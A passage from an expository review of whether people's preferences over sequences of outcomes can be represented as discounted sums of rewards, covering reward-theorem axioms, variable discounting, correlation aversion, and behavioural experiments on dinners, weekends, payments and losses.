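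### Which future should be delayed?

Bowling and colleagues include discounting directly, with an axiom called temporal γ-indifference. For every step t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for any futures A and B, the person is indifferent between

- a 1/(1 + γ(t)) chance of t followed by A, and B otherwise; and
- a 1/(1 + γ(t)) chance of t followed by B, and A otherwise.

Suppose t is a day spent waiting at an airport, A is a wonderful holiday and B is a dull one. If γ(t) = 1, the odds are even, so both options give the person an equal chance of each holiday and a 50% chance of a day at the airport. The airport day comes before the wonderful holiday in the first option and before the dull one in the second. The person must be indifferent between the two options.

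If γ(t) = 0.9, the delayed holiday has a 52.6 percent chance and the other 47.4 percent. Suppose the wonderful holiday is worth 10, the dull one 0 and the airport 2. The first option averages 0.526 × (2 + 0.9 × 10), or about 5.79. The second averages 0.526 × 2 + 0.474 × 10, also about 5.79, so the better odds exactly compensate for the delay. This condition is demanding because the same γ(t) has to work for every pair of futures, however good or bad they are.

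Their Markov Reward Theorem shows that a person's preferences satisfy the four axioms and this one exactly when

u(t·τ) = r(t) + γ(t) u(τ)

for some Markov reward r, which is unique up to a positive scale factor. To derive the formula, let B be stopping at once, with a utility of 0. The indifference then says that u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t) u(A), after multiplying through by 1 + γ(t), and u(t) is the reward.

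Bowling and colleagues also show that, given the other four axioms, their axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) may be any positive number. If γ(t) must always be 1, their axiom is equivalent to additivity. A standard discounted sum lies between these cases because γ(t) must be the same at every step but can be less than 1.

The robot that has to bring back one red and one blue block violates the axiom for every γ(t). It must prefer a blue block after a red one and a red block after a blue one, so its ranking of second blocks depends on the first block.

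When the axioms hold, an engineer can recover the rewards and discounts with little effort. Bowling and colleagues give a procedure that uses gambles to find the utility of each step occurring once and twice in a row. If one sunny day is worth 10 and two are worth 19, then γ(sunny) = 0.9. But these short sequences wouldn't reveal violations of the axiom in sequences that are longer or mix different steps.

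### Must a rational discount be constant?

The theorems so far allow the discount to vary from step to step. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) argues for letting it vary, because some reasonable preferences don't fit any constant γ.

Pitis gives the example of an agent that walks along a cliff forever. There are three parallel paths, and the agent can jump down a level but can't climb back up. Staying on the low path forever has a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. Pitis also assigns utilities to walks where the agent jumps down partway. At γ = 0.9, these utilities imply values of −20 for staying on the middle path and −30 for staying on the high path, which reverses their order.

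The following utilities would produce this reversal. Suppose that jumping from the middle path to the low one is worth 80 if done immediately and 70 if done a step later. With γ = 0.9, the reward for the extra step on the middle path is 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2, and the discounted sum of receiving −2 forever is −20. Suppose also that jumping from the high path is worth 70 immediately and 60 a step later. The reward for an extra step on the high path is then 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3, which gives a sum of −30. For any γ below 1, staying high is 10 worse than staying in the middle, although it should be 50 better.

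A variable discount fits all of these numbers. Steps on the middle path have a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875. Staying there is worth 0, and waiting one step before jumping is worth 0.875 × 80 = 70. Steps on the high path have a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5. Staying there is worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, and waiting one step is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60.

To argue that such preferences are rational, Pitis adds three axioms to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four. The agent's preferences must not depend on what it would do in situations it can never reach. Its ranking of plans for the next step must be the same before and after it takes the current action. The effect of outcomes on its preferences must vanish as they move further into the future. Pitis applies the axioms to pairs of a starting state and a complete plan, and proves that the value of an action is a reward plus a discount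 times the expected value of the next state. The reward and the discount can both depend on the current state and action.

Pitis allows a discount above 1 for some steps, provided that rewards are discounted in the long run. Earlier authors had ruled this out because repeating such a step forever could give unbounded utilities. He replies that the repetition may be impossible. For example, a chess program has no need to evaluate an endless series of the same opening move. Bowling and colleagues keep the discount γ(t) between 0 and 1.

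For any constant γ below 1, Pitis still constructs rewards that give the optimal plan its true value and leave it optimal. On the cliff, the agent would correctly jump to the low path. But the rewards may rank worse plans in the wrong order, as they do for the high and middle paths. This matters if the agent never finds the best plan and must choose among the others.

Pitis's argument shows that the axioms of rational choice don't require a constant discount, but not that anyone's discount varies this way. He points out that people can't easily express preferences between his state-and-plan pairs, because an agent only chooses between plans that start from the state it is in.

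### The correlation test

A simple choice between two gambles can reveal whether someone's multipliers vary. Suppose each of two days can be good or bad:

- Gamble A gives two good days on heads and two bad days on tails.
- Gamble B gives a good day and then a bad one on heads, and a bad day and then a good one on tails.

In both gambles, each day has a 50 percent chance of being good. They differ only in how one day's outcome is correlated with the other's. Economists call a preference for B correlation aversion.

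With a constant γ, both gambles have an expected return of ½(1 + γ)(r(good) + r(bad)), so the person must be indifferent. They must also be indifferent under hyperbolic discounting, or if the reward function changes with the season, because the expected value of a sum depends only on the chances of each outcome in each period, and these are the same in A and B. If the person prefers one gamble to the other, summed rewards therefore can't represent their preferences, whatever the discount curve and however strongly they dislike risk on a single day.

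With variable multipliers, the expected values are

A: ½[r(good) + m(good) r(good)] + ½[r(bad) + m(bad) r(bad)]

B: ½[r(good) + m(good) r(bad)] + ½[r(bad) + m(bad) r(good)]

and subtracting B from A leaves

½(m(good) − m(bad))(r(good) − r(bad)).

A good day has the larger reward, so the person prefers B if the future matters less after a good day than after a bad one. If, as before, a good day has a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 0.8, and a bad day has a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 1, then two good days are worth 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, one good day and one bad day are worth 1 in either order, and two bad days are worth 0. Gamble A is then worth 0.9 and gamble B is worth 1.0. The person who multiplies daily earnings prefers A because their multipliers are larger on better days.

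If every day is either good or bad, these multipliers give a sequence with k good days a utility of 5(1 − 0.8^k), which is 1, 1.8 and 2.44 for one, two and three good days. This person ranks known sequences by the number of good days, just as an undiscounted sum would, so only their choices between gambles can show that each extra good day is worth less to them than the one before.

### What people choose

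*Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion* (Andersen, Harrison and colleagues, 2016) reports a 2009 experiment that offered choices of this kind to 413 Danes chosen to represent the adult population. One lottery paid a large amount and then a small one, or the reverse. The other paid two large amounts or two small ones. For example, the amounts were 3,850 and 100 kroner for some participants and 2,000 and 250 for others. The payments were between two weeks and a year apart. Each person made 40 such choices with varying odds. Separate tasks measured how much participants disliked ordinary risk and how much they discounted the future.

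Andersen and colleagues then fitted a model in which a person adds up the discounted utilities of the two payments and raises the total to the power 1 − η. If η is 0, the model is an ordinary discounted sum, and if η is positive, the person is correlation averse. They estimated η at 0.32, clearly above zero, and the annual discount rate at 11.4 percent. With amounts of 3,850 and 100 kroner and no discounting, these estimates imply that a typical person would need about a 58 percent chance of two large payments to accept the all-or-nothing lottery, while someone who simply adds discounted utilities would accept any chance above 50 percent.

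Setting η to 0, which assumes that people add discounted rewards, also distorted the other estimates. The estimated discount rate fell to 7.7 percent, and people appeared more averse to ordinary risk. Allowing for non-constant discounting barely changed the estimate of η. But the estimates depend on the formula. Estimates from a more flexible formula also showed correlation aversion, but the discount rate fell to 1.3 percent.

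Rohde and Yu (2023), in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, measured these attitudes without assuming a particular utility formula. On average, people disliked positive correlation, where good outcomes come together, and liked negative correlation, where a good outcome offsets a bad one. But many were insensitive to correlation, as a discounted sum predicts. Andersen and colleagues estimated that only about 5 percent of their sample were neutral or preferred correlation. They predicted that figure from a model based on people's characteristics, so it is weaker evidence about how individuals differ.

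Rohde and Yu also found that most people's attitudes to positive and negative correlation differed, which violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Suppose a separate coin decides each of the two days. All four sequences then have a 25 percent chance, which is the same as tossing a coin to decide between gambles A and B. Under the axioms, the value of the independent gamble must be halfway between theirs, at 0.95 in the example, so moving from A to independence must change the value by as much as moving from independence to B. If the two changes differ, no reward function represents the person's choices as an expected sum, even with variable multipliers or a reward that depends on the whole history. Bowling and colleagues would distinguish such choices from the person's goals.

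If people maximise expected discounted sums, an unrelated risk next month also shouldn't affect their choice about next week. Andreoni, Feldman and Sprenger (2017), in *A Stream of Prospects or a Prospect of Streams*, tested this with 144 students and analysed the choices of 105. The students chose between $10 in a week and some chance of $20 in a week. On average, they wanted a 68.9 percent chance of the $20 to choose it over the $10. The average was 68.1 percent when both options also included a separate 90 percent chance of $19 in four weeks, and 69.9 percent when that separate chance was 10 percent.

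Individual answers were less stable. Only 43 percent of the comparisons between tasks showed no change, but changes towards more and less caution were equally common. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that people mostly evaluate independent risks in different periods separately. This supports summing rewards across periods, but the test would barely detect correlation aversion of the size found in Denmark. If we ignore discounting and count the $5 that every student received on both dates, the Danish estimates imply a fall of less than one percentage point when the 90 percent chance is added.

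An experiment that Andreoni and Sprenger published in 2012 gave less support to adding discounted rewards. People divided a budget between an earlier and a later payment. In one condition both payments were certain, and in the other each had an independent 50 percent chance of being made. Under an expected discounted sum, halving both chances halves the value of every division, so the best one doesn't change. But people put more into the cheaper payment when both were certain and divided the money more evenly when both were risky. A correlation-averse person would do this, because they may receive only one of the payments and don't want it to be the small one.

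### Separating attitudes to risk and time

Economists also looked beyond sums because a discounted sum uses the same reward function to determine how much a person dislikes risk and how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. Suppose the reward for x dollars is √x and there is no discounting. A coin toss between $0 and $100 is then as good as $25 for certain, since both have an average reward of 5. Getting $0 one day and $100 the next is as good as getting $25 on both days, since both have a total reward of 10. Because the two $25 answers must match, a discounted sum can't represent someone who avoids gambles but doesn't mind uneven consumption. Andersen and colleagues note that macroeconomists have had to assume absurdly high levels of risk aversion to explain why people seem so unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

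David Kreps and Evan Porteus proposed a more general model in 1978, and Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin developed it into a widely used formula in 1989. The idea is to value a plan in two stages. First, replace the uncertain future with the certain amount that the person considers equally good. Then combine that amount with today's consumption. In Epstein and Zin's version, the value of consuming x today and facing an uncertain value V′ from tomorrow onwards is

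V = [(1 − γ) x^ρ + γ (E[V′^α])^(ρ/α)]^(1/ρ)

where E means the average. The parameter α sets the attitude to risk, and ρ sets the attitude to unevenness over time. If the two are equal, the formula ranks plans in the same way as an expected discounted sum.

Take γ = ½, ρ = 1 and α = ½, and let the value of the last day be the amount received. Getting $0 today and $100 tomorrow is as good as getting $50 on both days, so the person doesn't mind unevenness between days. But a coin toss tomorrow between $0 and $100 is worth only as much as a certain $25 tomorrow.

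The drawback of this flexibility is that the person may care when they learn the outcome, even if they can't act on the news. Suppose they will get $100 today, and a coin toss will decide whether they also get $100 tomorrow. If the toss is tomorrow, the plan is worth ½ × 100 + ½ × 25 = 62.5. If the toss is before today's payment, the plan will be worth either 100 or 50 afterward, and the certain amount equivalent to that gamble is (½√100 + ½√50)², or about 72.9. They therefore prefer the early toss, although the possible sequences and their probabilities are the same.

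Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, like Bowling and colleagues, describe a gamble only by the probabilities of its sequences, so they treat these two tosses as the same gamble. Their theorems can't represent a preference for one toss over the other. An agent with Epstein-Zin preferences can still work backwards one step at a time, but it has to transform the values of possible next states before averaging them.

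Most experiments settle all the gambles by the end of the session, so they are a poor test of these models. Andreoni and colleagues note that most such models reduce to expected utility when all uncertainty is resolved immediately. In that case, Epstein and Zin's formula becomes the average of a power of a discounted sum, which is the form that Andersen and colleagues fitted to the Danish data. This form can still represent correlation aversion, but not the violations of the four axioms that Rohde and Yu found.

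## Do people value a sequence of good outcomes as the sum of its parts?

People value a few widely spaced payments at close to the sum of their separate values, but they often don't add this way when comparing different orders of the same pleasant events. The best-known evidence comes from Loewenstein and Prelec's small experiments on dinners and weekends. Some of the results count against the idea that people want good things early, some against the idea that they add, and some against the idea that they have a stable ranking of sequences at all.

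### Saving the better dinner for last

Loewenstein and Prelec asked 95 Harvard students to choose between a free dinner at a fancy French restaurant and one at a local Greek restaurant. The 86 percent who preferred the French dinner then answered two more questions. When offered only the French dinner, 80 percent wanted it in one month rather than two. When offered both dinners, a month apart, 57 percent wanted the Greek dinner first. So at least 37 percent of this group wanted the French dinner sooner on its own but later as part of a pair.

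The 57 percent who put the French dinner second are evidence against a γ below 1, but not against adding, since a sum with γ above 1 also puts the better dinner last. But preferring the French dinner sooner on its own requires giving the first month more weight than the second, and preferring it later in the pair requires the opposite, so no discount curve of any shape can produce both answers from a single reward function.

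A sum can still produce both preferences if the reward function differs between months. Suppose the French dinner is worth 10 in one month and 9 in two, the Greek dinner is worth 6 and 4, and having neither is worth 0. The French dinner on its own is better sooner than later, but Greek then French is worth 6 + 9 = 15, while French then Greek is worth 10 + 4 = 14. This requires people to discount the worse dinner much more steeply than the better one. Ericson and Noor found a weaker version of this pattern with small and large gift certificates.

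A variant of the experiment rules out this explanation too. Loewenstein and Prelec saw the same pattern when they replaced the Greek dinner with a dinner at home. Most people eat at home most nights, so "French in one month" and "French in one month, home in two" describe the same two evenings. The second description only reminds people of the other evening. No function of outcomes, additive or not, can represent this framing effect, because it gives each sequence the same value however someone describes it.

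The gap between the events also affects the order people prefer. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 48 visitors to a Chicago science museum to schedule two weekends away, one with an irritating aunt and one with former colleagues they liked. When the trips were on consecutive weekends, 90 percent put the aunt first. When the trips were 26 weeks apart, 52 percent did. When both trips were about six months away but on consecutive weekends, 83 percent put the aunt first.

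A γ above 1 would explain a preference for seeing the aunt first when the trips are on neighbouring weekends, but it would imply an even stronger preference for seeing her first when they are 26 weeks apart. Weights that vary freely could fit someone who switched the order for the longer gap, but only if they rose between the neighbouring weekends and still fell over the half-year. If the person would see the aunt first on any two neighbouring weekends, no weights fit, because they would have to rise every week and so could not fall over the half-year.

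### A shared dinner changes the choice

Loewenstein and Prelec's direct test of adding involved 51 museum visitors, who made two choices about their Saturday dinners over five weekends.

| Option | Weekend 1 | Weekend 2 | Weekend 3 | Weekend 4 | Weekend 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | French | home | home | home | home |
| B | home | home | French | home | home |
| C | French | home | home | home | lobster |
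| D | home | home | French | home | lobster |

Of the visitors, 88 percent preferred B to A, and 51 percent preferred C to D. The second choice differs from the first only in that both options end with a lobster dinner. This dinner adds the same amount to both sums, so no sum can represent preferring both B to A and C to D. At least 39 percent of the visitors must have had both preferences.

Random error doesn't explain the change. If people added up the values of the dinners and sometimes made mistakes, adding the lobster dinner to both options wouldn't change the difference between their totals, so people should split about the same way in both choices. Instead, the share who wanted the French dinner first rose from 12 to 51 percent.

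Adding last night's dinner to the state was enough to represent the diner who dislikes repetition, but a similar change isn't enough here. Suppose the reward for each weekend may also depend on the previous weekend's dinner. The lobster follows a dinner at home in both C and D, so it still earns the same reward in both, and the rest of the comparison is unchanged. Loewenstein and Prelec added the extra weekends at home for this reason. An earlier three-weekend version with 37 Yale students had given a similar result, but in that version the lobster came right after the French dinner in one option and after a dinner at home in the other. To represent the five-weekend choices, the state would have to record more of the history than the last dinner.

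Loewenstein and Prelec's explanation is that people like to spread good outcomes over the whole period. Option B puts the only treat in the middle, and option C puts one treat at each end. Option D leaves the first two weekends empty and puts both treats in the last three.

If people spread treats over an interval, their choices should depend on how long they think the interval is. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 101 museum visitors when they would use two coupons for expensive dinners. The median time until the second dinner was 8 weeks with no deadline, 12 weeks with a four-month deadline and 26 weeks with a two-year deadline. A deadline only removes options, so it shouldn't lead anyone with a fixed ranking of schedules to choose a later date. The visitors seem to have inferred from the deadline how long a period the two dinners should cover. Like the dinner at home, this is a framing effect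 that no function of the outcomes can represent.

### A formula for improvement and spreading

Loewenstein and Prelec built a model from these two motives. Take the total utility of a sequence of n periods and imagine spreading it evenly. For each period t, let d_t be the utility that the even spread would have provided by then, minus the utility that the actual sequence has provided. If d_t is positive, the person has received less than an even share so far and better periods lie ahead. The value of the sequence is

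Value = Σu + βΣd + σΣ|d|

where Σu is the total utility. Someone with a positive β likes improvement, and someone with a negative σ likes good outcomes to be evenly spread.

Let a dinner at home be worth 0, the French dinner 1 and the lobster dinner 2. For the three-weekend version of the experiment, the model gives these values:

| Sequence | d_1 | d_2 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0) | −2/3 | −1/3 | 1 − β + σ |
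| (0,1,0) | 1/3 | −1/3 | 1 + ⅔σ |
| (1,0,2) | 0 | 1 | 3 + β + σ |
| (0,1,2) | 1 | 1 | 3 + 2β + 2σ |

The last deviation, d_3, is always zero because both totals are complete by then. Without the lobster, the person prefers the French dinner on the second weekend if β is greater than σ/3, which is always true when β is positive and σ is negative. With the lobster, they prefer the French dinner on the first weekend only if β + σ is negative, which means that the desire to spread treats out (−σ) outweighs the desire for improvement (β).

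A better lobster dinner would not relax this condition. The condition is stricter in the five-weekend version with the same utilities, where −σ must be more than 1.67 times β.

This is a problem for the model, because Loewenstein and Prelec expected most people to have β greater than −σ. They reasoned that people dislike a declining sequence more than they like an improving one, but still like improvement. In the model, someone like this never reverses their choice when the lobster is added. In the first of two rating studies, the mean estimates were β = 0.28 and σ = −0.13. With those values, having the French dinner second is better by about 0.32 without the lobster and by 0.15 with it. The model then explains why the preference for waiting weakens but not why it disappears or reverses. A more general version also discounts outcomes by their actual delay. This offsets some of the preference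 for later dates, so that version can produce the reversal with a smaller −σ.

The formula also helps to separate improvement from interaction between periods. With three periods, Σd is simply the last period's utility minus the first's. If σ is zero, the value is therefore

(1 − β)u_1 + u_2 + (1 + β)u_3

which is a weighted sum. Liking improvement is thus compatible with adding, and only the spreading term violates separability. However, the weights depend on the length of the sequence. The third weekend has a weight of 1 + β in a three-weekend sequence but a weight of 1 in a five-weekend sequence, where it is in the middle. Even without the spreading term, the model doesn't give a single set of weights for sequences of every length.

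The full model keeps a weaker form of separability. Suppose someone has a fixed set of chores this month and a fixed set of holiday activities next month. The best order for the activities doesn't depend on the order of the chores, so the person can plan each month separately. But replacing a chore with something more pleasant can change the best order for the activities.

### Ratings of five weekends

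In their first rating study, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 52 museum visitors to rate 30 sequences of five weekends on a scale from 1 to 10. The sequences were all the possible orders of one very enjoyable weekend, two moderately enjoyable ones and two boring ones.

The average ratings reflect both a preference for improvement and a preference for spreading good outcomes out. With the weekends scored 2, 1 and 0, the declining sequence (2,1,1,0,0) received the lowest rating, 3.3, and the improving sequence (0,0,1,1,2) received 6.1. But the highest rating, 7.3, went to (1,0,1,0,2), which saves the best weekend for last and separates the boring ones. When Loewenstein and Prelec fitted the model to each person's ratings, β was positive for 77 percent of people, indicating a preference for improvement, and σ was negative for 67 percent, indicating a preference for spreading.

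They also fitted a discounted sum. The table gives the average correlation between actual and predicted ratings, with the moderate weekend fixed halfway between the other two in every row.

| Model | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Improvement and spreading | 0.52 |
| Discounted sum, any γ | 0.38 |
| Discounted sum, γ at most 1 | 0.08 |

Loewenstein and Prelec also report a correlation of 0.60 for their model, but for that figure they let the value of the moderate weekend differ from person to person, so it isn't comparable with the other two.

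Ordinary discounting fails mostly because it assumes that people want good things early. Allowing γ to exceed 1, while keeping it constant and still adding, raises the correlation from 0.08 to 0.38. The fitted γ was above 1 for 65 percent of people and averaged 1.23. The model with improvement and spreading raises the correlation further, to 0.52, but this is weaker evidence against adding. That model has one more adjustable number for the shape of preferences, and a sum with a separate weight for each weekend would have fitted at least as well as the sum with a constant γ.

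The model also overrates every sequence with two boring weekends in a row. For example, it predicts 4.4 for (1,1,2,0,0), which people rated 3.6. People therefore seem to care about which weekends fall next to each other as well as the overall spread.

Every sequence in this study contained the same five weekends, so the ratings can't show directly whether people add up the values of the weekends. Loewenstein and Prelec designed their second study, with 57 visitors, to test this. It used 18 "lean" sequences from the first study and 18 "rich" ones, which had two very enjoyable weekends and only one boring one. Many of the rich sequences differed from a lean one only in having a very enjoyable weekend in place of a boring one.

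When a very enjoyable weekend replaced the boring one at the end of the lean sequences, their ranking changed, which should not happen if preferences are separable. Among eight such sequences, (1,1,0,2,0) had an average rank of 5.5 and (2,1,1,0,0) had an average rank of 2.5, where higher is better. With the very enjoyable ending, the declining sequence rose to 3.8, while the one that already had its best weekend near the end fell to 4.1.

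Loewenstein and Prelec repeated this test for each of the five positions and rejected separability for every weekend except the first. Of the 36 changes in rank, 29 were in the direction that a desire for spreading predicts, including 13 of the 14 that were statistically significant. The evidence against adding goes well beyond the lobster example, but it comes from imagined weekends and visitors to one museum.

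### Adding up payments

Experiments with money have supported summation more. The psychologist Kris Kirby stated his conclusion in the title of a 2006 article, *The present values of delayed rewards are approximately additive*. Zarr and colleagues' experiment with series of $1,000 payments also favoured summation. They note that their result agrees with earlier work by Brunner and Gibbon, in which rats chose between rewards that were spread out and rewards that came one right after another.

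In *Tests of an indifference rule in variable-delay and double-reward choice procedures*, McKerchar and Mazur (2019) tested a hyperbolic equation, proposed by Mazur in the 1980s, that adds the discounted values of several rewards. They recruited 450 people online for three experiments with hypothetical amounts of $100, $1,000 and $5,000. Choices agreed well with the equation in the two experiments on pairs of rewards, one with an immediate and a delayed reward and the other with two delayed rewards. Choices agreed poorly with it in the third experiment, where a single reward could arrive after either of two delays.

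An earlier article from the same research, *Human choices between variable and fixed rewards* (2016), was less favourable. Hyperbolic discounting falls steeply at first and then flattens, so people who add discounted values can prefer an early and a late reward together to a single reward in between. At k = 0.5 per year, $50 now and $50 in four years are worth about $67 in total, while $100 in two years is worth $50. The experiments found no consistent preference of this kind. One suggested reason is that people follow simple rules when they answer hypothetical questions.

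Scholten, Read and Sanborn (2016), in *Cumulative Weighing of Time in Intertemporal Tradeoffs*, found a clearer failure with a similar choice. Participants chose between $1,000 in two years and two payments of $500, one in one year and the other in three. If reward is proportional to money, a discounted sum favours the two payments at any γ other than 1. But 71 percent of 429 Americans and 79 percent of 321 British people chose the single payment. A sum could represent this choice if $1,000 were worth more than twice as much as $500, but most economists assume that each additional dollar is worth less than the one before.

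When Scholten and colleagues had asked their students and colleagues informally, those who chose the single payment said that they would have the full $1,000 sooner. The researchers turned this idea into a "tradeoff model", in which people weigh the total utility of each plan against how long it takes to accumulate. The duration of a plan is the average of its payment dates, with each date weighted by the amount accumulated by then. For the two $500 payments, this gives

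(1 × 500 + 3 × 1,000) / 1,500 = 2.33 years

compared with 2 years for the single payment. The two plans have the same total, so the faster one wins. This value is not a sum over periods, because the weight of each date depends on earlier payments.

Scholten and colleagues then compared the tradeoff model with a discounted sum and with two versions of Loewenstein and Prelec's model. In one experiment, 520 British people made 26 choices between three-year payment plans. The researchers treated the four models as equally likely at first, then used each person's choices to calculate each model's probability. On average, the tradeoff model had a probability of 0.54, the discounted sum 0.17, and the two versions of Loewenstein and Prelec's model 0.16 and 0.12. A further experiment with 848 people gave almost the same figures. When about 240 students had a 1 in 40 chance of receiving one of their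 choices as campus food credit, the tradeoff model fell to 0.36 and the discounted sum rose to 0.29.

However, the plans in each pair had equal totals, and the researchers selected most of the pairs because discounting and the tradeoff model favoured different plans. In the first two of these experiments, a model in which people choose at random came second when the researchers included it. So the results are good evidence about how people choose between plans that are almost equally attractive, but they don't show that the tradeoff model predicts everyday financial choices better.

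Scholten and colleagues describe a similar experiment to the lobster one, but with money, which Read and Scholten published in 2012. People chose between $200 in a week and $400 in a year, and a minority chose to wait for the $400. When both options also included $50 tomorrow, people split evenly, and when both included $5,000 tomorrow, a majority chose to wait. The shared payment should cancel out of any sum, so these choices violate separability. But they may be sensible, because someone who is about to receive $5,000 has less need of $200 next week. If the state includes how much money the person has, a reward function may be able to represent these preferences.

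### Rising salaries and falling payments

How much people prefer rising payments also depends on the kind of income. *Conflicting motives in evaluations of sequences* (Frederick and Loewenstein, 2008) cites a 1991 study in which 83 percent of people preferred a salary that rose from $23,000 to $27,000 over five years to one that fell from $27,000 to $23,000. The falling salary pays the same total sooner, so anyone who could save some of it at interest would end up with more money.

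The preference for rising wages tends to reverse when payments aren't described as wages. Scholten and colleagues cite two experiments with real payments in which 80 and 62 percent of participants preferred a decreasing sequence to an increasing one with the same total. They suggest that people may prefer rising wages partly because they expect wages to rise.

People who value a sequence as the sum of its parts can also appear not to, if they expect it to continue past its stated end. Frederick and Loewenstein point out that people may read (2,3,4) as the start of (2,3,4,5,…) and (4,3,2) as the start of (4,3,2,1,…). In health studies, participants may not believe experimenters who tell them that a year of declining health will end with an immediate return to normal. They would then be choosing between longer sequences with different totals, and could prefer the improving one even if they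 only added up the outcomes.

Frederick and Loewenstein list other reasons for caring about order, and many of them are also compatible with a weighted sum. Someone who enjoys looking forward to a good dinner gets more from a later one, and larger weights on later periods can represent this. Ordinary discounting accounts for uncertainty and impatience, and a suitable reward function accounts for a fifth massage in a month being less enjoyable than the first. Contrast is harder to represent, since a dinner may seem better only because last week's was worse.

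### The same dinners at a different price

The way researchers ask about sequences also affects the answer. Frederick and Loewenstein repeated the French and Greek dinner experiment with 340 students and airport travellers. Of the half asked which order they preferred, 51 percent chose to have the French dinner last. Of the half asked which order they would pay more for, only 37 percent chose that order. When another 140 students answered both questions, nearly all gave the same answer twice, and about two-thirds chose to have the French dinner first. Frederick and Loewenstein think that questions about price remind people of the usual economic reasons for getting good things early.

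In another of their experiments, 181 students compared two labs' offers to pay them for taking part in a year-long study. Lab A would pay $2,000 now and $1,000 in a year. Lab B would pay $1,000 now, and the students stated how much it would have to pay in a year to be as attractive as Lab A. Someone who liked improvement for its own sake, and didn't discount, would accept less than $2,000. Only four students did. The average answer was $2,711, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.58 per year if people sum discounted rewards and reward is proportional to money.

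Frederick and Loewenstein also asked 100 people waiting for possible jury duty in Pittsburgh to spread 30 free half-hour massages over eight years. About 46 percent spread them roughly evenly, 34 percent put more in the early years and 20 percent put more in the later years. A discounted sum can represent an even spread if γ is close to 1 and each extra massage in a year adds less value than the one before. But people may simply have divided 30 by eight, and we can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right.

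These differences are a problem for any formula that gives each sequence one value, not just for sums. If someone prefers to have the French dinner last but would pay more to have it first, such a formula can represent only one of these answers. Fitting a discounted sum to people's choices may therefore give a γ above 1, while fitting one to the prices the same people would pay gives a γ below 1.

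### Where adding works best

The formula is most reliable when the sequences have clearly different totals, and least reliable when they contain the same outcomes in a different order. The choice Scholten and colleagues offered between one payment of $1,000 and two of $500 shows why. At γ = 0.9, the two payments have a discounted value of $814.50 and the single payment has a value of $810. Most people chose the single payment, even though its discounted value was lower, but the difference was less than 1 percent. Someone could make this choice every time and still value most payment plans at close to their discounted sum. This is one way Kirby's result can be compatible with frequent violations of separability.

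We know less about how much people would give up for a better order. All 30 sequences in Loewenstein and Prelec's first study had the same total, and in the second study people rated the lean and rich sequences on separate scales. The ratings show which orders people like, but not whether they would give up an enjoyable weekend to get one. Frederick and Loewenstein describe a more direct test by Christopher Hsee. People considered four dinners that rose in value from $20 to $50, and four that fell from $50 to $20 but were worth $10 more in total. Although 68 percent predicted the rising sequence would be the better experience, 51 percent chose the falling one.

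Adding should also work better when outcomes are far apart in time or have little in common. Loewenstein and Prelec suggest that people then have less reason to see them as a single sequence, and the choices about visiting the aunt support this for time. Most people wanted to get the visit to her over with when the two trips were a week apart, but they were almost evenly divided when the trips were half a year apart. The payments in Zarr and colleagues' experiment were at least a year apart, whereas the dinners and weekends that people failed to add were mostly a week apart. No experiment has varied the spacing, the type of outcome and the totals together, so it isn't clear how much each contributes to the difference.

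## How do people weigh gains and losses at different times?

The dinners, weekends and payments in these experiments were all gains. Loewenstein and Prelec left open whether their results would hold for losses, or for sequences that mix losses and gains. A loss is an outcome worse than the person's reference point, which is usually their current situation.

A discounted sum doesn't use a reference point to separate gains from losses. Suppose winning $10 has a reward of 1 and losing $10 has a reward of −1. Adding 1 to both rewards turns two wins and a loss into 2, 2 and 0, but the sum still ranks the possible orders the same way. The same is true of Loewenstein and Prelec's formula for improvement and spreading. If people prefer one order when the worst outcome is a small gain and another when it is a loss, neither formula can represent both preferences.

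### Losses shrink less with delay

In a 1981 study, Thaler asked people what payment in three months, one year or three years would be as good as $15 now. Collins reports in *Exponential discounting anomalies* that the median answers were $30, $60 and $100. If reward is proportional to money, these answers imply annual discount rates of 277, 139 and 63 percent. Thaler also asked similar questions about traffic fines that people could pay now or later, and those answers implied much lower rates. Economists call this difference the sign effect.

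Students at Zhejiang University of Technology in China showed the same effect when the gains and losses had the same amounts and dates. In one group of about 100, 82 percent preferred receiving 200 yuan in 26 weeks to receiving 300 yuan in 52 weeks. In another group of about 100, only 44 percent preferred paying 300 yuan in 52 weeks to paying 200 yuan in 26 weeks. If reward is proportional to money, each preference implies a discount of more than a third over the extra 26 weeks. If the students had discounted gains and losses equally, the two percentages should have been about the same.

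The size of the sign effect depends partly on whether people are asked about delaying an outcome or bringing it forward. Scholten and Read, in *Time and Outcome Framing in Intertemporal Tradeoffs*, describe how people discount gains more steeply when delaying them than when bringing them forward. For example, someone who expects $100 today might want $130 to wait a year, while someone who expects $130 in a year might want at least $115 to take it today. For payments, the difference is reversed. Thaler asked about delays, so his questions would tend to raise the discount rate for gains and lower it for fines.

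One explanation is that the expected date acts as a reference point, so getting the money late feels like a loss. A reward function can't represent this unless the state includes what the person expected, because the amounts and dates are the same in both cases.

### Single outcomes don't reveal the discount factor

Choices between single payments can't establish that a lower discount rate for losses requires a second γ. In *Time Preference*, Fishburn and Rubinstein (1982) studied preferences between outcomes that each arrive on one date, with nothing else happening. Manzini and Mariotti (2007), in *Choice Over Time*, present Fishburn and Rubinstein's theorem for gains and note that the original also covers losses. The theorem assumes that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that the person prefers more money to less and prefers getting it sooner. If they are indifferent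 between two dated payments, they must remain so when both are shifted by the same amount of time. Under these conditions, for any γ between 0 and 1, there is a reward function that reproduces all the person's choices.

Benoît and Ok (2007), in *Delay aversion*, give the formula. If a discount factor α and a reward u(x) fit the choices, then so do any other discount factor β and the reward u(x)^c, where c = ln β / ln α. Since α^c = β,

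β^t u(x)^c = (α^t u(x))^c

and raising positive numbers to a positive power doesn't change their order.

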